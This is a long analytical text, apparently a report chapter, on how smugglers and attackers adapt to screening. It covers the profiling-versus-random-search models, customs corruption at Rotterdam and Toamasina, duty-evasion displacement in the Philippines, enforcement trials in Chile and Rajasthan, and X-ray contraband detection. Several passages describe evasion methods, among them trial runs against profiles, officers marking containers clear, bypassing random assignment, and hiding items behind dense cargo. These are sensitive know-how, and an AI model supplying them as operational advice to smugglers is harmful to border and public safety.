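Under profiling, the airport searches 2% at random and uses the profile to pick the other 6%. Writing c for P(C), the chance that the profile flags the attacker, the probability is

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.75c + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 26% + 0.5c.

The two systems are equally good when c is 6%. That is the rate at which the profile flags passengers in general, so the profile helps only if it flags attackers more often than it flags everyone else. If a group has tested a member so often that c is practically zero, the probability of arrest falls to 26%, three percentage points below random selection. (The paper calls the gap four points, but its own figures give three.)

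No group can run endless trials, so Chakrabarti and Strauss used a simulation to see how many it needs. They drew threat index scores for terrorists and other passengers from two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 20. A moderately good profile gave terrorists an average score of 50 and other passengers 30, while a highly tuned profile gave averages of 70 and 20. For each number of trials from one to ten, the program simulated 7,000 attacks, with 75 randomly generated passengers on each trial flight. Once the group required four unflagged trials before an attack, profiling caught fewer terrorists than random selection did. At six trials the threat index was useless. The quality of the profile made little difference to either result.

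### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Chakrabarti and Strauss say openly that they set the detection rates arbitrarily. The break-even point doesn't depend on them. If a thorough search succeeds with probability h and basic screening with probability l, then

arrest probability under profiling − arrest probability under random selection = (c − 0.06) × (h − l).

The break-even point is 6% as long as thorough searches are better than basic ones. The invented rates affect only the size of the gap between profiling and random selection, and they make the possible loss from profiling much smaller than the possible gain. Against a group that tests the system perfectly, profiling's success rate is three percentage points lower than random selection's. Against an attacker who does no testing and whom the profile flags half the time, profiling succeeds 51% of the time and random selection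 29%. On these figures, random selection would catch more attackers overall only if more than 88% of them tested the system perfectly. That average is of little use to an airport worried about one well-organised group, but it is relevant to customs, which faces many smugglers of very different ability.

The analysis also assumes a static profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred from the Justice Department's periodic certification of the profile that it stayed the same for long periods. A customs service that retrains its model often could make trial results obsolete before the smuggler uses them. But trials in customs can lower a smuggler's risk score. If officers open a trial consignment and find nothing wrong, they add a clean result to the company's record, and models such as DATE use an importer's past fraud rate as an input.

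Scores also have to be stable, and this differs between the two kinds of customs offence. Someone hiding drugs in a load of fruit can first send the same fruit without the drugs, from the same exporter and with the same paperwork. A model that uses only the paperwork can't distinguish the trial from the real shipment. An importer who undervalues goods can't run such a test, because the false price is one of the model's inputs. An honest declaration shows only how the model scores the honest price, and testing a false price means committing the offence.

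In the model, trials cost the group nothing, and officers never arrest a member who carries no weapon. A real trial consignment costs money for goods, freight and duty, though the group may recover that money by selling the goods. The consignment also leaves records that connect a company with its partners, and investigators can search those records later.

The need for varied members is probably the hardest condition to meet. The simulation counts the trials of the member who finally attacks, but not those of the members flagged before them. Under the score distributions that Chakrabarti and Strauss used, roughly 60% of recruits would pass four trials in a row with the moderate profile, but only about one in eight would with the highly tuned one. The group therefore has to find many more people when the profile is better, even if the one it eventually sends is equally hard to catch. As evidence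 that terrorists are diverse enough, Chakrabarti and Strauss list people such as John Walker Lindh, a young Californian who fought for the Taliban, and the British "shoe bomber" Richard Reid. The list shows that terrorists in general are varied, but it includes people who had no connection to one another, such as Timothy McVeigh, so it is weak evidence of variety within one group.

### The reply from operations research

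Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, objected that Chakrabarti and Strauss assume a group has an unlimited supply of members whose risk ratings are independent. Under that assumption, even after five members have been flagged, the sixth is no more likely to be flagged than the first was. That would be true only if the intelligence services couldn't recognise connections between dangerous people. If they can, the members' ratings rise together, and the group may never find one who passes.

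They also added deterrence. In their model, a group attacks only if its chance of success is at least T, its deterrence threshold. Let C now stand for the probability that the system rates the attacker as high risk, r for the share of low-risk passengers searched at random, and p₁ and p₂ for the detection rates of basic and thorough screening. An attack succeeds with probability

(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p₂).

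In their example, a lone terrorist knows that C is 60%, p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85% and r is zero, and will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial run, the chance is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 41%, so the terrorist attacks. With a trial run, the terrorist has a 60% chance of being flagged, and gives up if flagged because an attack would have only a 15% chance of success. If not flagged, the terrorist attacks and has an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack after a trial run is 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%, lower than the 41% without one.

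The result is correct but depends on its assumptions. If the terrorist were willing to attack with a 15% chance of success, the chance of a successful attack would stay at 41% with or without the trial. If there were two terrorists with independent ratings, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed a trial, and the chance of a successful attack would rise to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett note that they could construct similar examples for groups, so the direction of the effect depends on how many members a group has, how closely their ratings are related and how easily the group gives up. Nobody has good measurements of these for terrorists. Smugglers who are deterred may send the goods another way.

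The attacks of 11 September 2001 support parts of both arguments. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that the hijackers took the same flights in advance, and Martonosi and Barnett accept that there were trial runs. But on the day, CAPS flagged six of the 19 hijackers, and staff picked three more because of problems with their travel documents. All nine boarded because the extra screening did not look for box cutters. The hijackers seem to have learned from their trial runs that being flagged would not stop them, rather than which of them would avoid being flagged.

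Both papers conclude that better basic screening may be worth more than a better profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculate that raising basic screening's detection rate from 25% to 40% would raise the probability of arrest under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett's probability of stopping an attack is approximately p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁) when r is small. Their guesses of 50% for C, 20% for p₁ and 50% for p₂ give 35%. Raising p₁ by five points while keeping the same advantage for thorough searches would raise the probability to 40%. A better profile would have to raise C by almost 17 points to match that.

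Deterrence could add to the benefit. If T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%, that five-point improvement lowers the overall probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%. Martonosi and Barnett describe their inputs as barely educated guesses and decline to make policy recommendations. In customs too, checking every consignment still works when smugglers know exactly how consignments are selected for further checks.

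### Insiders at Rotterdam

Smugglers don't have to work out the selection rule if a corrupt official can get their containers past it. In July 2017 a Rotterdam court sentenced a customs officer to 14 years in prison. He worked in the pre-arrival department, which selects containers for screening, and he took his clients' containers out of the system, according to DutchNews' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years* (2017). They paid him 7.5% of the value of the drugs. A smuggler interested only in money would pay that if the officer reduced the chance of losing the load by at least about 7.5 percentage points.

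The court convicted him over two transports, in November 2014 and April 2015, that together carried 3,400 kilograms of cocaine (NL Times, *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port*, 2017). Prosecutors estimated his proceeds at EUR 3.5 million or more (The Daily Herald, *Prison for corrupt Customs officer*). Before the trial he had admitted letting through at least five shipments (DutchNews, *There are more corrupt customs officials at Rotterdam port*, 2015). The DutchNews article links him to 3,000 kilograms seized in November 2014 and to another 400 kilograms whose discovery led to his arrest. The authorities therefore appear to have found both of the loads behind the conviction despite his help. Loads that nobody finds seldom lead to a prosecution, so court cases can't show how often this kind of corruption succeeds.

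KPMG counted 11 Dutch customs officers whom prosecutors had charged with drug imports or corruption since 2015, eight of them from the Rotterdam area, and warned that the true number of corrupt officers is unknown and probably much higher. Its researchers relied on published studies, internal documents, interviews and a staff survey, and did not interview convicted officers. They list several methods that officers have used:

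- marking a container "white" during the pre-arrival risk analysis, so that it needs no further check;
- skipping a check or recording a false result;
- selecting so many other containers that no capacity remains for the one with drugs;
- telling criminals which containers customs has selected, so that they can remove the drugs first.

Only the last of these is a leak in the ordinary sense, because in the others the officer changes the decision or its result. Smugglers can also buy information alone. TaxLive, a Dutch tax news site, reports a later case in which a Rotterdam court sentenced a customs employee to 43 months for selling data from the service's computer system. The data helped drug transports.

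### Why a leaked decision defeats a good model

Suppose a model selects 80% of the consignments that contain contraband, customs also examines 2% of all other consignments at random, and an examination finds contraband 90% of the time. A smuggler who knows nothing about the model has about a 72% chance of being caught. One who knows the model well enough to make any consignment look low-risk faces only the random checks, so the chance falls to 1.8%. A smuggler who knows the decision about each container before loading the drugs, or while there is still time to remove them, can avoid every examination. That smuggler's chance of being caught is zero, even if the model selects every consignment that contains contraband.

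Random selection normally limits what anyone can learn from past decisions, but it offers no protection once someone leaks the result. KPMG notes that criminals are interested in planned random checks as well as targeted ones.

Retraining doesn't help either. Information about one container is useless for the next, but an official who still has access can look up the new decision, whichever model produced it. To keep smugglers from using this information, customs has to remove the official's access or make the decision too late for smugglers to react.

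Selective labels already leave gaps in the training data, and false inspection results add wrong labels. If a corrupt officer opens a container of drugs and records it as lawful, the next model learns to give similar consignments lower scores, including those that honest officers would otherwise have examined.

### Corruption in Madagascar's main port

Criminal cases show how individual officers operated, but not what share of traffic is affected by corruption. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) estimates that share for Toamasina, the port that collects 78% of Madagascar's non-oil tax revenue. The port had only 16 inspectors on average. Importers use brokers to handle their declarations, and official rules require the computer system to assign each declaration to the active inspector with the fewest pending cases. Productive inspectors therefore handle more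 declarations, but brokers should have no influence over which inspector gets a particular one.

The researchers looked for pairs of brokers and inspectors who met too often. For each pair and each half-year, they calculated

excess interaction = inspector's share of that broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations.

For example, an inspector who handles 6% of all declarations but 30% of one broker's has an excess interaction of 24 percentage points with that broker. Some excess will arise by chance, so the researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and counted only pairs far outside the simulated range. Between January 2015 and November 2017, such pairs handled 10.3% of declarations. A second method, which allowed for differences in working days and types of goods, gave 10.1%. The figures were 0% and 1% in two groups of declarations that offered little reason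 to cheat because the goods were exempt from tax or from inspection.

Declarations from unusual pairings also looked different and were treated differently, though the pairings themselves don't prove corruption. When excess interaction was ten percentage points higher, the initial price was 5.9% lower relative to the median for similar imports, and the risk score was half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 9. With the characteristics of the goods, the inspector and the broker held constant, the same increase was associated with 20% faster clearance, a difference of about four hours. Inspectors were also 2.8% less likely to record fraud.

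The risk model worked here, but the inspector was free to disregard its warnings. A high risk score and a warning that the declared value was doubtful were the best predictors that a declaration would go to the wrong inspector. Brokers had the most to gain from a friendly inspector when the goods were highly taxed and undervalued, which is also when the model gave the clearest warnings.

Chalendard and colleagues estimate that tax revenue from the affected declarations would have been 26% higher without the scheme, and the port's total revenue 3% higher. In any half-year, the two most corrupt inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. Yet the most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because manipulation brought them the most valuable cargo, so a manager who judged inspectors by revenue would have rated them highly.

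The researchers did not observe any bribes, but they infer that brokers paid IT staff, and perhaps the port manager, to get the inspector they wanted. When the researchers presented their first results, the port manager acknowledged that manipulation was common. The estimates cover only this scheme. If every inspector had been equally willing to take bribes, brokers would have had no reason to choose among them, and the researchers would have found nothing with this method.

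### What random assignment does and does not fix

On 18 November 2017, customs handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already helped with risk analysis. GasyNet used its own software to assign declarations at random, and the excess pairings almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that someone had been manipulating the old system, since an innocent cause, such as a broker's specialised goods, would have kept producing excess pairings under the new one.

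Random assignment makes it harder to arrange a deal in advance. If two of 16 inspectors with equal workloads are corrupt, a broker who used to get one of them every time now gets one an eighth of the time. The broker can still approach whichever inspector receives the declaration, and that becomes easier as the number of corrupt inspectors grows. Random assignment also would not have stopped the Rotterdam officer, who arranged for his clients' containers to skip inspection. To reduce that risk, customs would have to randomise or double-check the work of the people who select containers.

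Random assignment also fails if someone can keep declarations out of the draw. Within a few months, IT staff at Toamasina had found a way to do this, apparently by briefly switching off the trigger that sent new declarations to GasyNet. They withheld 7.2% of import declarations, and these went disproportionately to inspectors who had dealt with the same brokers too often before the reform. The excess pairings returned only among these declarations. GasyNet's draw was still random for every declaration it received, so a test of the draw alone would have found no problem. GasyNet discovered the missing declarations by comparing its daily list with the list of declarations that had cleared customs.

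Giving inspectors better information does not remove the same weakness. In a companion study in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helps curb customs fraud, but that corruption appears to make it less effective.

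## What smugglers did when enforcement tightened

In 1990 the Philippine government closed a loophole for imports from nine places and left the rules for all other imports alone, so those other imports suggest what would have happened without the change. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) used the episode to measure displacement, which occurs when illegal activity shifts to another method, route or group after enforcement tightens on the original one.

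### Closing a loophole in the Philippines

The Philippines paid private inspectors to examine some imports before they left the country of origin. The inspectors checked each consignment's value and tariff code and reported to Philippine customs, which still collected the duty. From November 1989 to February 1992, they inspected only goods from Brunei, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Consignments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large consignments or understated the value of those slightly above the limit. The government cut the limit to $2,500 on 2 May 1990 and to $500 on 1 November, both times without warning.

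Importers reacted quickly. After the May cut, the share of the nine places' imports arriving in consignments of $500 to $2,500 rose sharply, and after the November cut it fell just as sharply. Imports from other countries did not shift in this way.

The larger shift was to export processing zones, areas where licensed manufacturers can import materials free of duty. Goods bound for the zones were also exempt from inspection before departure. Someone with access to a zone could therefore bring goods in untaxed and divert them to the domestic market. People in the Philippines told Yang that this happened.

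| Share of imports by value | Nine places, before | Nine places, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consignments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.07% | 3.67% | 1.89% | 1.92% |
| Consignments under $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Goods bound for the zones | 4.89% | 9.09% | 5.24% | 5.73% |

The "before" period runs from November 1989 to April 1990, and the "after" period from November 1990 to February 1992. Relative to other countries, the zones' share for the nine places rose by 3.7 percentage points. Yang's preferred estimate keeps each combination of origin and product at its pre-reform weight, so that a change in the mix of goods doesn't count as displacement. On that basis, the zones' share rose by 2.7 points and the share of consignments between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 points.

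All three categories together rose by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.3, so Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance stayed the same. But the data are also compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. The evidence for the move into the zones is much stronger than the evidence that total avoidance did not change. A customs service that monitored only small consignments would have seen the fall of 1.7 points and considered the reform a success.

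Some of the move to the zones may have been lawful. A manufacturer that had been splitting consignments could relocate to a zone and become legally exempt from duty. A boom in zone factories supplied from Japan or Taiwan could produce the same figures, although Yang found no sign that imports from the nine places were already diverging from other imports in the 18 months before April 1990.

The reform also lost money. Yang estimates that over 15 months it brought in $21.9 million in extra duty and saved $2.7 million in inspection fees, but added $28.0 million in other inspection fees and lost $33.3 million in duty to the zones, for a net loss of $36.8 million. Even if nobody had moved to the zones, the extra inspections would have cost $6 million more than they brought in. The government paid at least $225 per inspection and the average tariff was 17.8%, so inspecting a consignment worth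 less than about $1,260 cost more than the entire duty on it.

### Why some importers switch and others cut back

Yang explains the move by the different costs of the two methods. Splitting consignments takes little preparation, but the importer pays for extra packaging and paperwork every time, and an alert officer may notice a series of identical small packages. To use a zone, the importer must first set up a firm there or find one willing to help. After that, each consignment costs little to bring in, because officers have little reason to look closely at duty-free goods.

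Let M be the amount a firm imports, τ the tariff per unit, and x the share of its imports on which it evades duty. Method i has a fixed cost Fᵢ and a variable cost vᵢx², which grows faster than x because evasion is harder to hide on a large scale. The importer gains

B = τMx − vᵢx² − Fᵢ.

The gain is greatest when evading slightly more would save exactly as much duty as it costs, that is, when τM = 2vᵢx. The best share is therefore x = τM/(2vᵢ), and substituting it into the first equation gives a gain of

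B* = (τM)²/(4vᵢ) − Fᵢ.

Now suppose that method 2 has the higher fixed cost and the lower variable cost (F₂ > F₁ and v₂ < v₁). The importer prefers it if

(τM)²/(4v₂) − F₂ > (τM)²/(4v₁) − F₁,

which rearranges to

τM > 2√(v₁v₂(F₂ − F₁)/(v₁ − v₂)).

The left side, τM, is the duty an honest importer would pay. High tariffs and large volumes increase it, while the cost of setting up method 2 stays the same, so importers with large duty bills switch. Tighter enforcement against method 1 raises v₁, which lowers the threshold, so switching becomes worthwhile for more importers.

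An invented example shows how this affects total evasion. One importer owes $60,000 in duty and another owes $80,000. Method 1 has no fixed cost, and enforcement raises v₁ from $50,000 to $100,000. Method 2 has a fixed cost of $20,000, and v₂ is $40,000.

| | Importer owing $60,000 | Importer owing $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1, before | evades 60%, gains $18,000 | evades 80%, gains $32,000 |
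| Method 1, after | evades 30%, gains $9,000 | evades 40%, gains $16,000 |
| Method 2, before and after | evades 75%, gains $2,500 | evades 100%, gains $20,000 |

Both importers start with method 1. After enforcement tightens, the smaller one keeps using it and halves its evasion, while the larger one switches to method 2 and evades all of its duty. The total duty they evade falls only from $100,000 to $98,000, because the larger importer's increase nearly offsets the smaller one's reduction.

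The Philippine data broadly fit the model. Yang compared 21 product groups with average tariffs from about 15% to 49%. For a group with a typical import volume, such as paper products, a tariff ten points higher was associated with an additional fall of 1.6 points in the share of imports arriving in consignments of $500 to $5,000, and an additional rise of 1.6 points in the share going to the zones. Importers were therefore probably not just trying to avoid inspection delays, which would be equally annoying for goods with a low tariff. The pattern is also evidence, though not decisive, against explaining the shift by an unrelated boom in zone factories.

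The model fits the data imperfectly. It predicts that a higher tariff should make less difference where import volumes are already large, because most importers are already above the threshold. But Yang's coefficients imply that in machinery, the largest group, a higher tariff went with less displacement. The data also gave import volumes by product rather than by importer, so this is a rough test of a theory about individual firms.

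These findings concern duty evasion. Yang suggests that drug smugglers face a similar choice, because frequent searches of air passengers make using couriers less attractive than hiding drugs in a container of lawful goods, which takes more preparation but can carry far more. This suggestion can't be tested with the Philippine data.

### Fish sellers who learned what inspectors overlooked

Customs data rarely show how offenders learn. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studies this learning through a randomised trial at outdoor markets in Chile rather than at a border. The offenders were stallholders selling Pacific hake in September, when Chile bans catching and selling it because the fish are reproducing.

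Fish vendors in Chile travel between markets in groups called circuits, usually returning to each market twice a week. For September 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections by the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, and left the other 23 uninspected. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and had to pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Among the inspected circuits, 39 had visits on a predictable schedule and 44 on days that changed from week to week. Separately, 49 had one visit a week and 34 had two. Some circuits, inspected or not, were in areas where the agency also asked consumers not to buy hake.

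To measure sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers on about 900 visits to stalls. The shoppers looked like ordinary customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. The inspectors did not know about the study.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, relative to markets with neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. But some vendors had moved the fish to a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban, which made inspectors much less likely to fine them. When these hidden and disguised sales are included, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

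How inspectors scheduled their visits made a considerable difference. The figures below count hake sold in any form.

| Inspection schedule | Change in share of stalls selling hake, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

The gap between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors facing predictable visits seem to have moved their sales to other days and markets. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake, and less likely to hide it, at markets inspectors had not visited before than at markets they had. However, Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for convenience, so this comparison is not randomized.

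Hiding hake and selling it as frozen were unusual at first, but by the last week of the month almost 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits did one or the other. After a fourth inspection, practically all of them did. The number of stalls selling hake was shrinking, however, and of all vendors in inspected circuits, 7.2% sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold it hidden. The freezing was mostly a pretence, since stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer frozen hake, and many vendors told the shoppers it was fresh. The shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. In closer uninspected markets, 4% of vendors used one of them, so news of the inspections had apparently spread.

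Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which every visit teaches vendors how likely inspections are and also what inspectors overlook. Let A be the fine, e the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, g the chance that hiding the fish works, and c the cost of hiding it. Selling openly leads to an expected fine of eA, while selling from the cooler costs e(1 − g)A + c. Hiding is therefore the cheaper option when

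egA > c.

Each visit raises both e and g, so vendors who keep selling become more likely to hide the fish. Visits could make vendors either more or less likely to sell at all. Suppose the fine is $200 and extra visits raise e from 0.3 to 0.4 and g from 0.2 to 0.5. The extra visits then lower the expected fine for selling hidden fish from $48 to $40.

This could explain why two visits a week appeared to work less well than one, but the evidence for that difference is weak. If frequency made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 28% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspection does worse only until vendors have little left to learn. The researchers also had not specified their tests of the learning model before the trial. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by the research network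 that supported the trial, presents both unpredictable and less frequent visits as more effective, but only the result for unpredictability is strong enough to rely on. Sernapesca has since made its enforcement less predictable and aimed it at the most strategic markets.

### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan helped study a similar question with drunk drivers. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first named the three best roads in their area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned some stations to hold every checkpoint on the best road and others to rotate among all three on random days. Both groups held checkpoints one to three times a week, from 7 to 10 p.m. Control stations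 carried on as before and held almost no checkpoints. Surveyors visited them on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven of those nights.

The main outcome was the number of accidents in a station's whole area, including roads that police never checked. If drivers simply took another road and crashed there, the figures would include it. Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the estimate for deaths is imprecise. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. For all stations with checkpoints, the reductions were 17% and 25%. (The paper's abstract gives these last two figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but its text gives them for both kinds together.)

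Where police always used the same road, they caught fewer drunk drivers per night as checkpoints became more frequent. Accidents in the area had not fallen significantly, so the lower count was not proof that drunk driving was declining. Where checkpoints rotated among roads, the number caught per night did not fall as checkpoints became more frequent. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that drivers avoided the fixed checkpoints by changing routes and had no comparably safe route when the checkpoints moved.

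One result fits this account less well. In the week after the campaign, the police held a final check on the second-best road in each area. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at stations that had rotated their checkpoints than at control stations. They also caught 32% fewer at stations that had kept every checkpoint on the best road, where drivers would be expected to have moved to the second-best. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on one road assumed that the other was also risky. That effect wore off after about 39 days. Only 109 stations held the final check, so these figures are less certain than the accident data, and they don't show where the drivers avoiding the fixed checkpoints went.

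Smugglers probably adapt more thoroughly than these drivers did, because a smuggling group can pay someone to watch the road. The drivers the police caught were mostly individual motorcyclists, and Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread within days.

### Inspection programmes that raised revenue

Importers could not always find another way to avoid duties when governments paid for inspections. About 50 developing countries, like the Philippines, had hired private firms to inspect imports before departure. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, compared duty collections across countries from 1980 to 2000 and found that they rose on average by 15 to 30% in the first five years of a programme. The additional revenue was 2.6 times the programme's cost. Importers also undervalued and misclassified goods less.

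Governments chose when to start these programmes, so other reforms might explain the increase. Yang found that revenue from other taxes hardly changed, so an economic boom or a general tax reform is an unlikely cause. Average tariffs did not rise at the same time. The result also held when Yang looked only at periods when a country kept the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. An unrecorded reform within customs could still explain some of the increase.

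Yang reconciles the two papers by the share of imports that inspectors covered. During the study period, the Philippine programme applied to less than half of imports. In the countries that reported a figure, inspectors usually covered 80 to 90%, so importers had fewer ways around them. In March 1992 the Philippines extended its programme to essentially all imports. This explanation is plausible, but Yang supports it by comparing one country with an average of many, and those countries differed from the Philippines in other ways too.

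Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, found more mixed results. They estimate that inspection before departure reduced customs fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. Their theoretical model also allows fraud to rise or fall, because an inspection report changes the incentives for importers and customs officers to collude. The reduction in the Philippines need not contradict Yang, who measured the effect of closing one exemption in an existing programme. A programme can reduce fraud overall even if one attempt to tighten it achieves nothing. The result for Argentina is harder to reconcile with a general claim that inspection works, and an average rise across dozens of countries can easily include some where fraud got worse.

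### What makes displacement full or partial

Displacement is likely to be complete when offenders have an unguarded alternative that costs them little more than the old method. Customs can remove alternatives by widening coverage, or make them more expensive to start using. In the invented example, suppose the government makes zone access harder to obtain, which raises the fixed cost of method 2 from $20,000 to $30,000. The importer owing $80,000 would now gain only $10,000 by switching and $16,000 by staying, so it stays and cuts its evasion to 40%. Tighter checks on method 1 had achieved almost nothing by themselves, but with the higher fixed cost, total evasion falls to $50,000. Stricter licensing might therefore do more than another round of inspections, unless licence holders start selling access.

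The same reasoning suggests that enforcement changes who offends. Small importers cut back because they can't justify the set-up cost, and large ones switch to better-hidden methods. The number of offenders may then fall a good deal while the duty lost hardly changes.

Offenders also need time to discover the alternative. The Chilean vendors needed several visits to learn what inspectors would overlook, and some Rajasthani drivers avoided a road that police had never checked. An evaluation in the first weeks of a crackdown may therefore measure deterrence before most displacement has happened. But if enforcement is temporary, it may end before offenders learn how to avoid it.

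Finally, a corrupt officer can turn partial displacement into full displacement. Suppose three smugglers can use a mountain path at a cost, including expected seizures, of 40%, 75% and 90% of their loads' value, and new patrols add 30 percentage points to each. If officers at the official crossing are honest, only the first smuggler can still make a profit, and the other two stop. If an officer there lets loads through for 60% of their value, the second and third smugglers were already paying the bribe before the patrols arrived, and now the first joins them. All three loads still cross the border, and the officer could probably raise the price. This arrangement depends on smugglers trusting the officer to take the bribe rather than seize the load. Trust builds more easily when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, so moving officers between posts may reduce smuggling more than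 adding patrols on the path.

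## How X-ray image models detect contraband and how they fail

A smuggler who keeps a consignment's risk score low may still have to get it past a scanner, since some ports, such as Douala, scan almost every container. An X-ray image shows the goods themselves rather than what someone wrote about them, but they appear as overlapping shadows, which makes contraband hard for both people and models to pick out.

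### How the image forms

A scanner sends X-rays through the load and measures how much radiation reaches a detector on the other side. For a single material,

I = I₀e^(−μx),

where I₀ is the intensity that leaves the source, I is the intensity that arrives, and x is the thickness of the material. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. The product μx is called the optical depth. When the rays pass through several objects in a row, their optical depths add up:

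I = I₀e^(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …)).

Each point in an X-ray image records only the total attenuation along the beam's path. Suppose the attenuation coefficient, μ, is 0.3 per centimetre for steel and 0.04 for food. Two centimetres of steel and 15 centimetres of food then both have an optical depth of 0.6, so both let 55% of the radiation through and look equally dark. The image also doesn't show which object is in front. Analysts and models therefore have to rely heavily on outlines, which cross each other in a full suitcase.

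Dense cargo also hides objects by weakening the signal. A package with an optical depth of 0.2 darkens an otherwise empty part of the image by 18% of full brightness, or 46 levels on a 256-level scale. Behind cargo with an optical depth of 4, the same package changes the brightness by less than one level.

Many baggage scanners measure X-ray attenuation at two energies, which helps distinguish materials, and display the result in colour. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual code: orange for organic materials such as clothes and plastic, blue for inorganic ones such as iron, and green for mixtures. Computed tomography (CT) scanners measure the load from many angles and calculate the attenuation at each point in three dimensions, so objects that overlap in a flat image appear separately.

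The exponential law also affects how researchers make training images. If one object lets through 50% of the radiation and another 40%, the two together let through 20%. Averaging two pictures, a standard method with photographs, would give 45%. In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead added optical depths to produce 3,000 realistic images of contraband behind other objects. Their model answered 72.8% of multiple-choice questions about X-ray images correctly when its training included these pictures, and 64.7% when it did not.

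### Containers and suitcases

Containers need much more penetrating X-rays than suitcases, so cargo scanners typically use energies of several million electronvolts, dozens of times those of baggage scanners. At these energies, attenuation depends mostly on how much mass the beam passes through and less on what that mass is made of, so materials are harder to tell apart. Many cargo images are a single grey side view, in which a package of drugs takes up a tiny part of a 12-metre container.

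*Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, a 2016 review, reports that smugglers hide contraband in containers among lawful goods, inside the packaging, or behind real or false partitions. They also intercept other people's containers to plant contraband and recover it later, a method known as rip-on/rip-off. The review distinguishes two uses of image analysis. In assisted inspection, software helps an officer interpret an image. In assisted selection, the software's findings feed into the risk analysis used to decide which containers to examine. Assisted selection works only if the port can scan all its containers quickly.

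The public datasets that researchers use to compare models contain mainly X-ray images of baggage and parcels, so most of the measurements below are only indirect evidence of how well a model would work on containers.

### What the models look for

An object detector searches for items on a fixed list, such as guns and knives. It converts the image into numerical features and proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Boxes above a chosen confidence become alerts. Researchers train the detector on images in which people have drawn a box around every listed item. Such work on cargo goes back at least a decade. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) covered only cars and had funding from the scanner manufacturer Rapiscan.

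An anomaly detector can be trained without examples of contraband. In one common design, a network learns to compress images of lawful loads and then rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar shapes badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image marks a suspicious area. Lithuania's DIRVA searches for anomalies. Anomaly detection suits a container of identical boxes better than one holding a family's furniture, where nearly everything is unusual but lawful.

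Software can also compare the image with the declared goods. A model learns what loads under a given tariff code usually look like and flags containers whose contents don't match. This can expose squared logs declared as sawn timber, but a few kilograms of cocaine in a genuine load of timber may not change the overall pattern enough to trigger a flag.

Most published measurements concern object detectors, and their usual score is mean average precision (mAP). In mAP50, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A detector with a lower confidence threshold finds more items but also produces more false alarms, so the score averages precision (the share of detections that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of items found), and then over all types of item. An mAP50 of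 90% therefore does not mean the detector finds 90% of contraband. A badly drawn box or a wrong label can also lower the score, even if an officer would have opened the bag anyway.

*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) compared ten detectors on six public datasets.

| Dataset | Origin of the images | mAP50, worst to best detector |
|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | Staged by inspectors at an airport | 79–93% |
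| CLCXray | About half staged, half from subway stations | 71–77% |
| SIXray | Subway stations | 83–91% |
| HiXray | Airport | 81–86% |
| PIDray | Airport, subway and railway checkpoints; includes deliberately hidden items | 78–90% |
| EDS | Staged; trained on one scanner, tested on another | 42–65% |

No detector was best on all six datasets. Three add-ons designed for X-ray images made a modern general-purpose detector worse on all of them.

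### Rare contraband and staged images

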